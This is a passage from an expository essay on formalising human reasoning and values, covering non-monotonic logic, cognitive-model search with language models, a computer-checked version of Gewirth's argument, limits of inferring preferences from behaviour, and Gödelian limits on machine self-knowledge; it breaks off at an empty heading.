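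Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen used logic programming, a method of computing with conditional rules, to explain it. They read the first premise as "if she has an essay to write and nothing abnormal is the case, she will study late". People assume that nothing is abnormal unless they have reason to expect an abnormality, just as travellers assume that trains missing from the timetable do not run. The added premise suggests a possible abnormality, that the library is closed. The rule then becomes "if she has an essay to write and the library is open, she will study late", and since nobody has said that the library is open, the conclusion no longer follows. The textbook premise suggests another reason for studying but no abnormality, so the original conclusion still follows.

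A computer can carry out every step of this once the premises are in the right form. But to put them in that form, someone has to know enough about libraries to recognise that a closed library prevents studying, whereas the lack of a textbook does not.

Other explanations fit the same responses. Oaksford and Chater treat "if A then B" as the claim that B is probable given A, and the added premise lowers that probability by reminding people of what could go wrong. Cariani and Rips keep modus ponens as a valid rule. In their view, a conditional is true if its "then" part holds in every relevant situation in which its "if" part holds. Mentioning the opening hours makes situations with a closed library relevant, and the first premise is no longer true once those situations are included. So people may withdraw a conclusion because their rule allows exceptions, because they rely on probabilities,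 or because they have stopped believing a premise.

### Rules for what is normally the case

Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor published a set of axioms for reasoning with exceptions in 1990, now known as System P. The axioms concern statements of the form "if A, normally B". Some of the rules are:

| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| And | If A, normally B; if A, normally C | If A, normally B and C |
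| Or | If A, normally C; if B, normally C | If A or B, normally C |
| Left logical equivalence | If A, normally C; A and B are logically equivalent | If B, normally C |
| Cautious monotonicity | If A, normally B; if A, normally C | If A and B, normally C |

Under cautious monotonicity, a conclusion still holds when we learn something we already expected. Birds normally fly and normally have feathers, so birds with feathers normally fly. The rule does not let us infer that penguins normally fly, because birds are not normally penguins.

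Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter tested the rules And, Or and left logical equivalence in four experiments published in 2005. They interpreted "normally" as a high probability and calculated which probabilities of the conclusion were consistent with those of the premises. If 90% of a hotel's guests are tourists and 80% arrive by train, the 10% who are not tourists and the 20% who do not arrive by train make up at most 30% of the guests, so at least 70% must be tourists who arrive by train. The proportion can't exceed 80%, because only 80% arrive by train. Participants gave their own estimates for such problems, and these agreed fairly well with the limits. They seldom rated a combination as more probable than one of its parts, which is a well-known error in other experiments.

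This is encouraging evidence for System P as a description of people's reasoning, but the experiments did not test cautious monotonicity, the rule that handles new information. They also assumed that "normally" expresses a probability. Someone who reasons directly with probabilities and has no rules about what is normal would be expected to give the same answers.

### Automated searches for models of the mind

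Psychologists can compare only the theories they have thought of, so some have begun to automate the search for new ones. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices. They translated 160 psychological experiments into plain English to create Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 participants. They then added a small number of parameters to Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, and trained them to predict the participants' choices.

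The training data left out a tenth of the participants. Centaur predicted these people's choices better than the existing cognitive models did in all but one experiment. Its average error (negative log-likelihood) was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur therefore typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the cognitive models and 56% for Llama. It also kept its lead in a version of one experiment that replaced spaceships with magic carpets.

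The results for logical reasoning are much less impressive. Binz and colleagues left logical reasoning experiments out of the training data, then tested Centaur on people's answers to questions based on a law school admission test. Llama typically assigned a probability of about 15% to the answer a person actually gave, and Centaur assigned 19%. They had no cognitive model to compare Centaur with.

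Critics accept that the dataset is valuable but doubt that Centaur explains much. One critique is titled *Centaur: A model without a theory*. Science (2025) reported objections that Centaur recalls far more digits than people can and responds with superhuman reaction times. Another critique, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, raises the possibility that the model predicts choices without using the task itself. For example, if people tend to repeat their last choice, a program that sees their earlier choices could often predict the next one without knowing what the options are.

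That subtitle seems fair if a theory has to state principles. We could list every prediction Centaur makes and use William Craig's trick of repeated sentences to turn the list into axioms, but we would learn nothing about how people reason. The model may still help someone find principles. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain how people had chosen between two products on the basis of four experts' ratings. From its several explanations they picked one that caught their attention, which was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. They wrote this as a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the new model did not. In these cases people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority, so Binz and colleagues replaced the strict two-step rule with a weighted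 average of both considerations. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the original rule scored 181.7, the revised one 71.7 and Centaur 72.5.

The revised rule predicts as well as Centaur and can be stated in one sentence, which makes it a much better candidate for a descriptive axiom. But it applies to one kind of choice in an experiment with fewer than 100 participants, and the researchers used their own judgement to choose and revise the explanation.

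Other programs search for readable models directly. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes GeCCo, in which a language model writes candidate theories as short Python programs, receives a report on how well each predicts people's behaviour, and revises them. Another program, SPICE, trains neural networks on the behaviour and then looks for simple equations that describe what the networks have learned. GeCCo's search is subject to the biases of its language model's training data, whereas SPICE's equations can express fewer kinds of theory.

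The resulting programs can predict behaviour well without being believable. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) adds a filter that rejects implausible models and a step that removes redundant parameters. On three tasks, its models performed about as well as models designed for each task. Without the added structure, the search tended to produce models that violated constraints on behaviour. These constraints come from psychologists' ideas about what a mind could be doing, so people must decide what counts as a plausible answer before the search can run automatically.

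### Separating rules from slips

Even a large record of inferences fits many systems of rules. Suppose that 60 of 100 people accept an instance of modus tollens. Perhaps everyone has the rule and 40 people slipped, or perhaps only 20 people have it and the other 80 guessed, half of them correctly. Testing the same people again might help, because in the second case the same 20 would be right every time. But a theorist who prefers the first explanation can account for that result by adding that some people are more careless than others.

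To choose between such explanations, psychologists distinguish competence, the rules a person has, from performance, how she uses them when tired, distracted or short of memory. People probably have more competence than their answers show. In one experiment, participants solved syllogisms more accurately the second time, although nobody had told them which answers were right or warned them of a second test. Johnson-Laird (1999) adds in *Deductive Reasoning* that people need some competence before they can acquire expertise in logic, much as the adoption problem suggests.

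The distinction also makes theories harder to refute, since a theorist can blame any wrong prediction on slips. She therefore needs independent evidence about where slips should occur. In an unpublished study, Johnson-Laird and Jane Oakhill found a correlation of 0.7 between people's working memory and their accuracy on syllogisms. This makes it plausible that limited memory causes errors, but it hardly favours one theory of competence over another, because proofs and mental models both take up working memory.

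### Frege's objection

Gottlob Frege argued in the late nineteenth century that even if psychologists found the correct descriptive rules, these would not be laws of logic, because they would concern what people take to be true rather than what is true. He imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. Frege would say that they suffered from a previously unknown kind of madness, whereas a psychologist could only record the difference.

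According to Hanna's *Rationality and Logic* (2006), Frege and the philosopher Edmund Husserl also held that the laws of logic are necessary and can be known without observation, whereas psychological laws are generalisations from experience that could have been otherwise. For example, in the syllogism about bakers, an accurate law of human thought would include the tendency to conclude that none of the chemists is an artist, even though the inference is invalid however many people make it.

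A psychologist who only wants descriptive axioms can accept all of this. Oaksford and Chater, who want to defend people's rationality, argue that researchers have judged people by the wrong norm and should use probability theory instead. But they have to justify the probabilistic norm on other grounds, and Khemlani and Johnson-Laird point out that people following the proposed shortcuts sometimes violate it too.

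Hanna agrees with Frege that logic does not reduce to empirical psychology, but he denies that the two are unrelated. He proposes that all rational animals have an innate "protologic" that is binding on them and that they use to construct every logical system, classical or otherwise. If he is right, studying the mind could reveal something about how people ought to reason. But experiments would show at most that people have a protologic, and the claim that its principles are binding would still need a philosophical argument.

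Another reply takes competence as the norm, meaning the judgments people would make on reflection. Most people who make the mistake about the bakers would presumably withdraw it once someone described a chemist who paints, so their considered verdict agrees with logic. This works less well where people stand by their answers, as many do with the Allais choices. L. Jonathan Cohen also disagreed with Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett about whether considered verdicts can set the standard. Any attempt to infer what people value from what they choose faces the same difficulty, because some of their choices may be mistakes too.

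## Deriving human values from agency, choices and judged cases

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth avoided the problem of mistaken choices by starting from the fact that people act for purposes, whatever they choose. He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept a moral principle or contradict herself. Computer scientists have mostly worked from behaviour, or from cases that people have already judged.

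### Gewirth's argument from agency

Each agent is supposed to go through Gewirth's argument for herself, so its steps are in the first person. In outline, following Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, they are:

1. I act voluntarily for a purpose I have chosen.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
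4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Suppose a woman walks to a shop to buy bread. In step 2, she regards her purpose as "good" only in the sense that she values the bread enough to go and get it, and a burglar regards his purpose as good in the same sense. If she were locked up or too ill to stand, she could not get the bread or do much else. So whatever she wants, she has reason to want freedom and well-being, but nothing so far is a moral claim.

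Step 5 turns her need into a demand on other people. Step 6 extends the demand to everyone. If she claims the right because she is an agent with purposes, she has to grant it to every other agent with purposes.

### The computer-checked version

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs and helps find them. Its built-in logic has no symbols for "ought" or "I", so they added them by combining a logic of conditional obligation with David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who is speaking and when. In Kaplan's logic, a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it, as "I am here now" is. This fits Gewirth's claim that every agent must accept the argument from her own point of view.

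The proof also needed premises about the main concepts:

| Concept | Premise |
|---|---|
| Agency | Being an agent is essential to anyone who is one. |
| Goodness (a) | Whatever someone acts for is good for her. |
| Goodness (b) | If a purpose is good for her, so is anything she needs to achieve it. |
| Goodness (c) | If something possible is necessarily good for her, it ought to be the case. |
| Freedom and well-being | Everyone needs them for every purpose, and anyone could have them or lack them. |
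| Obligation | If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. |
| Interference | Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it is not possible. |

The program derives step 5 from these as follows. My freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me, so by (c) I ought to have them. They therefore ought to be possible, so nobody ought to interfere with them, which is what Fuenmayor and Benzmüller mean by a right. An ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. A second program found a small imaginary world in which all the premises are true, so they do not contradict one another.

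The conclusion therefore follows from these premises in this logic. Proving this is a real achievement, since philosophers have disputed the argument for decades. The proof revealed that Gewirth relied on unstated premises, including some of those about goodness and interference. He also used the principle that "ought" implies "can", which the proof needed in the amended form shown in the table.

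A valid proof does not establish that its premises are true. The premise about interference implies that if an avalanche makes it impossible for a hiker to survive, somebody must have interfered with her. A narrower premise might avoid this, but someone would have to choose it. The program also cannot determine whether the symbols mean what Gewirth meant. In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller write that "every formalization is an interpretation" and concede that there is no mechanical way to check a formal theory against the unstated concepts behind it. They use Gewirth's theory to test their method and do not defend the theory itself.

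### From "I need this" to "others must grant it"

Most critics attack step 5. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in the early 1980s that needing something is different from having a right to it. Two people who apply for the same job may each need the other to withdraw, but neither has to think the other ought to.

Gewirth replied that freedom and well-being are unlike a job because no agent can do without them. If the woman denies that other people ought to leave her free, she must accept that they may interfere with her. But she can't accept this, because she believes she must have her freedom.

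This reply seems to use "accept" in two senses. The woman can be unwilling to be locked up, and resist as hard as she can, while still believing that the people who lock her up break no rule. Her need is more urgent than the job applicant's, but it is still a fact about what she needs.

In the formal version, the disputed step is premise (c), which doesn't specify whose reasons its "ought" refers to. An egoist could accept the premise if it means only that the woman has reason to protect her own freedom, but then no duty for other people follows. If it means that everyone has reason to protect her freedom, the duty follows, but an egoist would reject the premise. Gewirth's conclusion depends on the second reading, and the computer can't be used to decide between the two.

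### Separating what people want from how well they pursue it

Behaviour might provide the evidence about values that agency alone does not, but it depends both on what a person wants and on how well she pursues it. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task in which a child points to one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and so receive two, although they understand the rule. If we assumed that they choose well, we would have to conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

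Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford, argues in an online post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, that we could not correct such mistakes however much we knew about the person. He describes an agent, H, that can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1). An outsider controls a third button, X. H presses B(0) every turn until the outsider presses X, then presses B(1) until the outsider presses X again, and so on.

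Suppose H runs for six turns and the outsider presses X once, after the third. H presses B(0) three times and then B(1) three times. Armstrong considers three goals that H might have:

| Possible goal | Successful turns | What pressing X does |
|---|---|---|
| Press B(0) | 3 of 6 | Overrides H's wishes, like forced brain surgery |
| Press B(1) | 3 of 6 | Frees H from a constraint, like a tiresome social obligation |
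| Press B(0), then B(1) after X | 6 of 6 | Changes which button H enjoys pressing |

We know exactly how H works, but this does not tell us which goal is the right one.

One reader replied that H has no goals, just as a retractable pen doesn't want to write. Another suggested that an agent has a goal only if it predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the action that best serves the goal. These are good objections to treating H as a model of a person, but Armstrong answered that many human values we have not examined closely are much like H's, because they shift with influences that may or may not matter to us.

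### The reversed planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn the example into a general result. It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what someone is trying to achieve from what she does. A reward function R gives a number to every action in every situation, according to how much the person wants it. A policy π specifies what she does in every situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all her skill and all her biases:

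p(R) = π.

An observer can learn at most the policy π, and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R from it. For any reward function, some planner produces π. The simplest such planner ignores the reward and always returns π.

We can also reverse any planner. Let −R be the reward function that gives every action the opposite number, and let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

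(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

The reversed planner with the reversed reward therefore produces exactly the same behaviour. Consider a chess player who usually plays well but blunders when she is short of time:

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| p | R | She wants to win, but time pressure leads her to blunder. |
| −p | −R | She wants to lose, but goes about it so badly that she usually wins. |
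| Perfectly rational | 1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other | She wanted to make every move, including the blunders. |
| Always returns π | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and plays out of habit. |

Watching more games does not help, because all four accounts predict the same moves in every possible position.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The second account of the chess player looks contrived, so we might expect this rule to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward.

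Suppose the shortest program for the player's policy has 1,000 lines. If a planner and a reward fit her behaviour, applying the planner to the reward gives her policy, and this step takes only a few more lines. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than 1,000 lines. The last two accounts in the table consist of the policy plus a few lines, so they are among the simplest possible. The second account is the first with two minus signs added, so the two are almost equally complex. We therefore can't determine whether the player wants to win or lose by preferring simpler accounts.

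Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the last two, because it has to specify which moves were mistakes and how large each was. This is plausible, since people's judgements about rationality vary between cultures and can change within one person, as when some of Slovic and Tversky's subjects changed their minds about the Allais choices. But the result about reversed rewards does not depend on this conjecture.

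The result does depend on the programming language. In a specially designed language, the sensible account could have a one-character name and every other account a very long one. But the designer would already need to know which account was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short, which seems fair. They also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not solve the problem.

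### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge every day whether someone's action reflects what they wanted or a mistake, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want or how rational they are, which observation alone can't supply. Psychologists who separate competence from performance make a similar choice when they decide which answers to count as slips.

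A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they more often choose the options they value more. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If tea is worth 2 to someone and coffee 1, she chooses tea with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 73%. An observer who sees her choose tea 73% of the time can infer that it is worth 1 more to her than coffee. The assumption rules out the reversed account, in which she usually chooses what she wants less. But it leads to wrong inferences when people make systematic mistakes. For example, if a child is given the tray she doesn't point to, but keeps pointing to the one with more treats, the observer would infer that she prefers fewer treats.

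A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested assuming that people learn from experience. Suppose a small child can eat either a cupcake or a cricket. She tries the cricket first and cries, but by the fiftieth time she reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If her choices improve with practice, she probably prefers the cupcake. Assuming that she learns is more believable than assuming that she was rational from the start, although it doesn't help with mistakes that people never learn to avoid.

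Looking inside the person might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money and think her cards are better than Bob's, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, we could check its code to see whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would have to trust that a variable named "cards" represented cards, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way.

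Armstrong later outlined a method that relies on people's thoughts more than on their actions. It has three main steps:

1. Collect the person's judgements that one outcome is better than another, or that some action was a mistake. Include what she would think in situations she has not faced, but leave out "unreasonable" situations, such as those involving drugs or brain surgery.
2. Give each preference a weight according to how strongly she holds it, and combine them into a single utility function. Most are simply added together. Preferences about what kind of person to be can be combined in a way that gives most influence to whichever is least satisfied, so that a large gain in wealth does not make up for losing all generosity.
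3. Let her preferences about her own preferences change the weights, or even the method of combining them.

This avoids inferring wishes from actions, so a reversed planner is no longer a problem. But someone has to decide which situations are reasonable and how to measure strength, and Armstrong describes some of his choices as somewhat arbitrary. He aims for an adequate result rather than the best one. The method also gives great weight to what people already think, so if there are moral truths that most people would reject, it would preserve their errors.

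### What later research can identify

Even an observer who knows the planner exactly can't fully recover the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that an expert's behaviour determines her reward only up to a "potential", a number Φ(s) attached to each situation s. If moving from s to s′ gives her r, and β is the factor by which she discounts the next period, we can replace r with

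r + βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing what she does.

For example, let β be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for being in a café and 0 for being at home. Going from home to the café now adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her reward. Going home in the next period subtracts 10, which is worth 9 today, so the changes cancel out. If she instead stays in the café forever, she loses 1 in every later period, and these losses are also worth 9 today. The extra rewards therefore give her no reason to change her plans, and we can't tell from her behaviour whether she receives them.

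This ambiguity is less serious than the reversed planner, because it does not affect which actions are best in the same environment. Reviewing earlier work, Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers can also reduce the ambiguity by observing someone in several environments. They are more concerned about wrong models of behaviour. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have evidence that people give extra weight to the immediate present. Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to find an entirely accurate model of behaviour, and they calculate how far real behaviour can depart from the common models before the inferred reward goes wrong.

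Other researchers replace a detailed model with a limit on how bad someone's choices can be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes a limit on how far each of several imperfect people may fall short of the best possible performance on a task. Its method then finds the rewards consistent with everyone's behaviour under these limits. This is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality, but the limits are still inputs. An observer who assumes that the chess player falls only slightly short of her goal has already excluded the possibility that she wants to lose.

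Experiments can also help once we have assumed what form the biases take. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that an observer who sees only a person's actions can't identify certain fixed biases without intervening. We don't yet know whether passive observation could identify biases that depend on the person's beliefs. But no intervention would solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the policy in their theorem already includes how the person would respond to every intervention.

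These methods can be very useful with suitable assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. We can reasonably assume that drivers are mostly trying to reach their destinations by routes they like, but we have no comparably safe assumption about how well people pursue friendship or a good life.

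### Principles from judged cases

Asking people to judge actions could also avoid the problem of mistaken choices. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson (2014) took this approach with GenEth, a program that extracts ethical principles from cases on which ethicists agree. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that imply the right answer in every example and never the wrong one.

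The Andersons applied their approach to patients who refuse treatment. A doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. In a simplified version, we score each option from −2 to 2 on two duties, preventing harm and respecting autonomy. Then we subtract the rejected option's scores from those of the option the ethicists chose:

| Case | Ethicists' choice | Harm prevented | Autonomy |
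|---|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of a false rumour | Try again | +4 | −2 |
| Patient refuses the same antibiotic because of a long-held religious belief | Accept | −4 | +4 |

The program starts with a rule that prefers any option to any other. This gives the right answers but also the wrong ones, so the program adds minimum differences in score until the rule no longer prefers a rejected option. Requiring a difference of at least −3 on both duties is enough, but the rule then no longer covers the second case. The program therefore adds an alternative condition, a difference of at least +3 on autonomy. The resulting principle is to prefer an option if it is much better for autonomy or not drastically worse on either duty.

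Two cases give only a crude principle. Suppose a third patient refuses a mild cold remedy because of a false rumour, and the ethicists would accept the refusal. If challenging it scores 1 better on harm and 2 worse on autonomy than accepting it, the principle supports both options. The program then has to tighten the principle, for example by requiring a difference of at least 2 on harm before a doctor challenges a refusal based on a rumour.

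If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, no rule can fit both, so someone must add a duty, use finer scores or reconsider a verdict. The search for a principle is formal, but people choose the cases and describe them in terms of duties. The Andersons tested their principles by giving 28 questions to five ethicists, who agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. This is encouraging, but five ethicists are a small sample and the questions covered only a few kinds of dilemma.

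Even perfect agreement would not identify a unique principle. *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) compares the axiom that an outcome must be efficient with the axiom that the rule used to reach it must be efficient. Someone who picks an efficient outcome by luck satisfies the first axiom but not the second. A program that learns only from cases and their outcomes cannot distinguish two axioms that allow the same outcomes in every case, even if it is trained on every possible case. To learn a person's reasons as well as her verdicts, the program needs information about those reasons.

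More recent work uses language models to write the principles in ordinary English. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) starts with pairs of answers and a record of which one someone preferred. A language model suggests principles that could explain the preferences, and the method groups similar suggestions and keeps those that best predict the data. The researchers then measure the share of preferences that a language model can reproduce when given the principles. In one test, they reversed people's recorded preferences. A capable model did worse than chance on the reversed preferences because it tended to agree with the original ones, but it did better than chance when given the principles.

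So a short list of principles can carry real information about a set of judgements. GenEth's principles are exact conditions on scores, but a principle such as "prefer the more concise answer" does not specify how much detail to give up for brevity. The language model has to decide that in each case, so the written principles leave out part of what produces the verdicts.

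## What a reasoner can prove about its own axioms

Suppose psychologists publish a set of axioms and rules that describes exactly what a certain woman can come to know about mathematics. She reads it and wonders whether the description is correct and whether all the axioms are true. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 limit what she can find out, and later logicians worked out fairly precisely where the limit lies.

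### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms that a program can list and rules that a program can apply. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic has a sentence about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. Either that sentence or its negation is true, so the system cannot prove every truth about whole numbers. By the second theorem, such a system also cannot prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses its own consistency.

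A stronger system may be able to prove that sentence. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) gives the example of second-order arithmetic, which proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent but can't prove its own consistency. Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on without end.

Gödel argued in 1951 that nobody can consistently claim to see with certainty that all the axioms of some system are correct and also claim that all the mathematics she can prove follows from them. If she sees that the axioms are correct, she also knows that they are consistent, because truths cannot contradict each other, and their consistency does not follow from the axioms. Gödel allowed that some program might list everything a human could prove, but thought we could never be certain that everything on its list was correct.

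### A formal model of a knowing machine

Turning this into a theorem about knowledge requires exact rules for "know". In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, Alexander (2011) treats a machine, conscious or not, as the set of sentences it knows, such as "1 + 1 = 2" and "I know that 1 + 1 = 2". The set is recursively enumerable because a program can list its sentences.

Write K(φ) for "the machine knows φ". The axioms are:

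| Axiom | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The machine knows basic logic. | K(φ) for every tautology φ |
| It knows what follows by modus ponens from what it knows. | K(φ → ψ) → (K(φ) → K(ψ)) |
| It knows arithmetic. | K(φ) for every axiom φ of Peano arithmetic |
| It knows that the three axioms above hold of it. | K(φ) for every instance φ of them |
| It is factive, meaning that it knows nothing false. | K(φ) → φ |

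A machine that lists every sentence is not factive, because its list includes "0 ≠ 0". A machine that lists exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic is factive but cannot prove that it is, because some instances of "if I know φ, then φ" are not theorems of Peano arithmetic.

Alexander considers two further kinds of self-knowledge. A machine knows that it is factive if K(K(φ) → φ) holds for every φ. It knows its own program if, for some particular program, it knows that it knows exactly the sentences that program prints.

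### Why a machine cannot know both

William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that no machine satisfying these axioms can have both kinds of self-knowledge. Alexander's shorter proof uses Gödel's method of giving every sentence a code number, so that sentences about numbers can also describe sentences. Suppose the machine runs program 57. Gödel's method yields a sentence G that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "program 57 never prints G". The proof then runs as follows:

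1. G is true exactly when program 57 never prints it.
2. The machine knows G exactly when program 57 prints it.
3. So the machine knows G exactly when G is false.
4. Suppose G is false. Then the machine knows G, so by factivity G is true. This is a contradiction, so G is true.
5. The machine can reach the same conclusion. It knows enough arithmetic for step 1, it knows its own program, which gives step 2, and it knows that it is factive, which step 4 requires. So it knows G.
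6. Then program 57 prints G, so G is false, which contradicts step 4.

Only step 5 requires the machine to know that it is factive. If the machine is factive without knowing it, steps 1 to 4 still show that G is true, and step 3 then implies that the machine does not know G. An outsider who knows the machine's program and knows that the machine is factive can therefore prove a sentence that the machine cannot. In Reinhardt's original argument, knowledge of factivity was part of a more general condition, which made it easy to conclude that no knowing machine could know its own program.

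### Knowing one without the other

A machine can know its own code or know that it is factive, meaning that everything it knows is true, without knowing the other. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2018) constructs a factive machine that knows exactly which program it runs. For each program number e, he defines a system whose axioms include Peano arithmetic, every statement of the form "I know φ exactly when program e prints φ", and statements that the machine knows these axioms. The system leaves out the assumption that the machine is factive.

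Given any e, we can write a program that prints everything that follows from the corresponding system. For most e, this program is not program e, so the system's statements about the machine are false. But by a theorem of Stephen Kleene, there is some e for which program e prints exactly those consequences. If the machine knows exactly the sentences that this program prints, its statements about its own program are true. Its other axioms are also true, so everything it derives is true. The machine is therefore factive, but by Reinhardt's theorem it cannot know this.

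Timothy Carlson proved the other possibility in 2000, confirming a conjecture of Reinhardt's. A machine can know that it is factive and that it runs some program, as long as it does not know which. In the same way, a person can know that some ticket won the lottery without knowing of any particular ticket that it won. Koellner sets out the difference in symbols, with K as the set of everything an idealised human mathematician could prove and Fₑ as the set of sentences that system number e proves:

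| Claim | In symbols | Consistent with the axioms? |
|---|---|---|
| Some system proves exactly what she can prove. | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| She knows that some system does. | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular system that she knows to be the one. | ∃e K (K = Fₑ) | No (Reinhardt) |

These axioms include her knowledge that she is factive, which is why the last claim fails.

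### What a person could learn about her own axioms

The woman who reads the psychologists' description can still know a great deal about her axioms. For example, she can know exactly what the axioms of Peano arithmetic are and that they are true. She then also knows that they are consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove, so they don't completely describe what she knows. The contradiction arises only if she knows both that a list is complete and that everything on it is true.

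She would probably find it easier to do without knowing her program than without knowing that what she knows is true. "Know" implies truth, so it would be odd for her to accept "this program prints exactly what I know" but not "if I know it, it is true". With beliefs, she would more easily do without the claim that they are all true, because most people expect some of their beliefs to be false. She might therefore accept a complete description of her mathematical beliefs without being able to endorse everything in it. That would be enough for descriptive axioms, but a complete set of normative axioms that she could certify as correct would be much harder to get.

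An observer could still identify her program and prove that what it prints is true, if the observer knows enough that she doesn't. Alexander shows that in a series of machines, each can know the exact program of every machine and know that all the earlier ones are factive.

However, machines cannot get around the limit by certifying each other. Suppose two machines, Ann and Beth, each know both programs and know that the other is factive. Ann can work out that Beth's program prints "if Ann knows φ, then φ", for any φ. Since Ann knows that Beth is factive, she can conclude that each of these statements is true. Ann therefore knows both her own program and that she is factive, which Reinhardt's theorem rules out.

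### Does it follow that people are not machines?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can be a correct model of the mind, because for any machine someone proposes, there is a sentence that the machine cannot prove but a person can see is true. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar conclusion.

But the person can see that the sentence is true only if she knows that the machine is consistent. Koellner describes a system that nobody knows to be consistent, which is Peano arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture connected with prime numbers. This system is consistent if and only if the conjecture is true, so we would have to prove the conjecture to know that the system is consistent. Hilary Putnam raised the more practical objection to Penrose that a program describing the whole human mind might be too long for anyone to read.

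In a 1967 critique of Lucas, Paul Benacerraf raised the possibility that a person is a machine but cannot know which one. Theorems by Reinhardt and Carlson show that this is consistent, at least under the axioms Koellner uses. Koellner thinks these axioms cover every assumption that Lucas and the early Penrose made explicit. If he is right, their arguments cannot succeed without new assumptions.

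Reinhardt later used these axioms to prove a weaker claim that Gödel had made in 1951. Either no program lists everything an idealised human mathematician could prove, or there are truths about numbers that she could never prove. So if there is a complete set of axioms for human mathematics, it would leave some truths unprovable.

### Finite and inconsistent reasoners

Real people are not much like the machines in these theorems. Koellner's axioms assume that the idealised mathematician knows every truth of first-order logic, and most of these truths contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. People also contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorems don't apply to an inconsistent system, because it proves every sentence, including the one stating that it is consistent.

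This is a good reason not to apply the theorems directly to people, but a similar problem arises for a real person with finitely many beliefs. Suppose a woman is told, correctly, that a certain program prints every mathematical sentence she will ever believe, and she trusts that all of these beliefs are true. If she works through steps 1 to 4, she will believe the sentence G for that program. The program therefore prints G, so G is false and one of her beliefs is mistaken. She can avoid this by never concluding G, but then she fails to believe something that follows from what she already believes.

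People also correct their mistakes, which a machine that only adds to a list of what it knows never does. In *Normativity and mechanism*, McCarthy (2018) argues that models of mathematical reasoning in which added information can remove a conclusion change the debate significantly. But allowing for revision does not make human reasoning easy to capture in a formal model. McCarthy also finds that such a model cannot capture some very elementary inductive inferences if it meets a certain condition of rational coherence and a program could carry out its rule for revising beliefs.

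### Is knowledge a clear enough notion?

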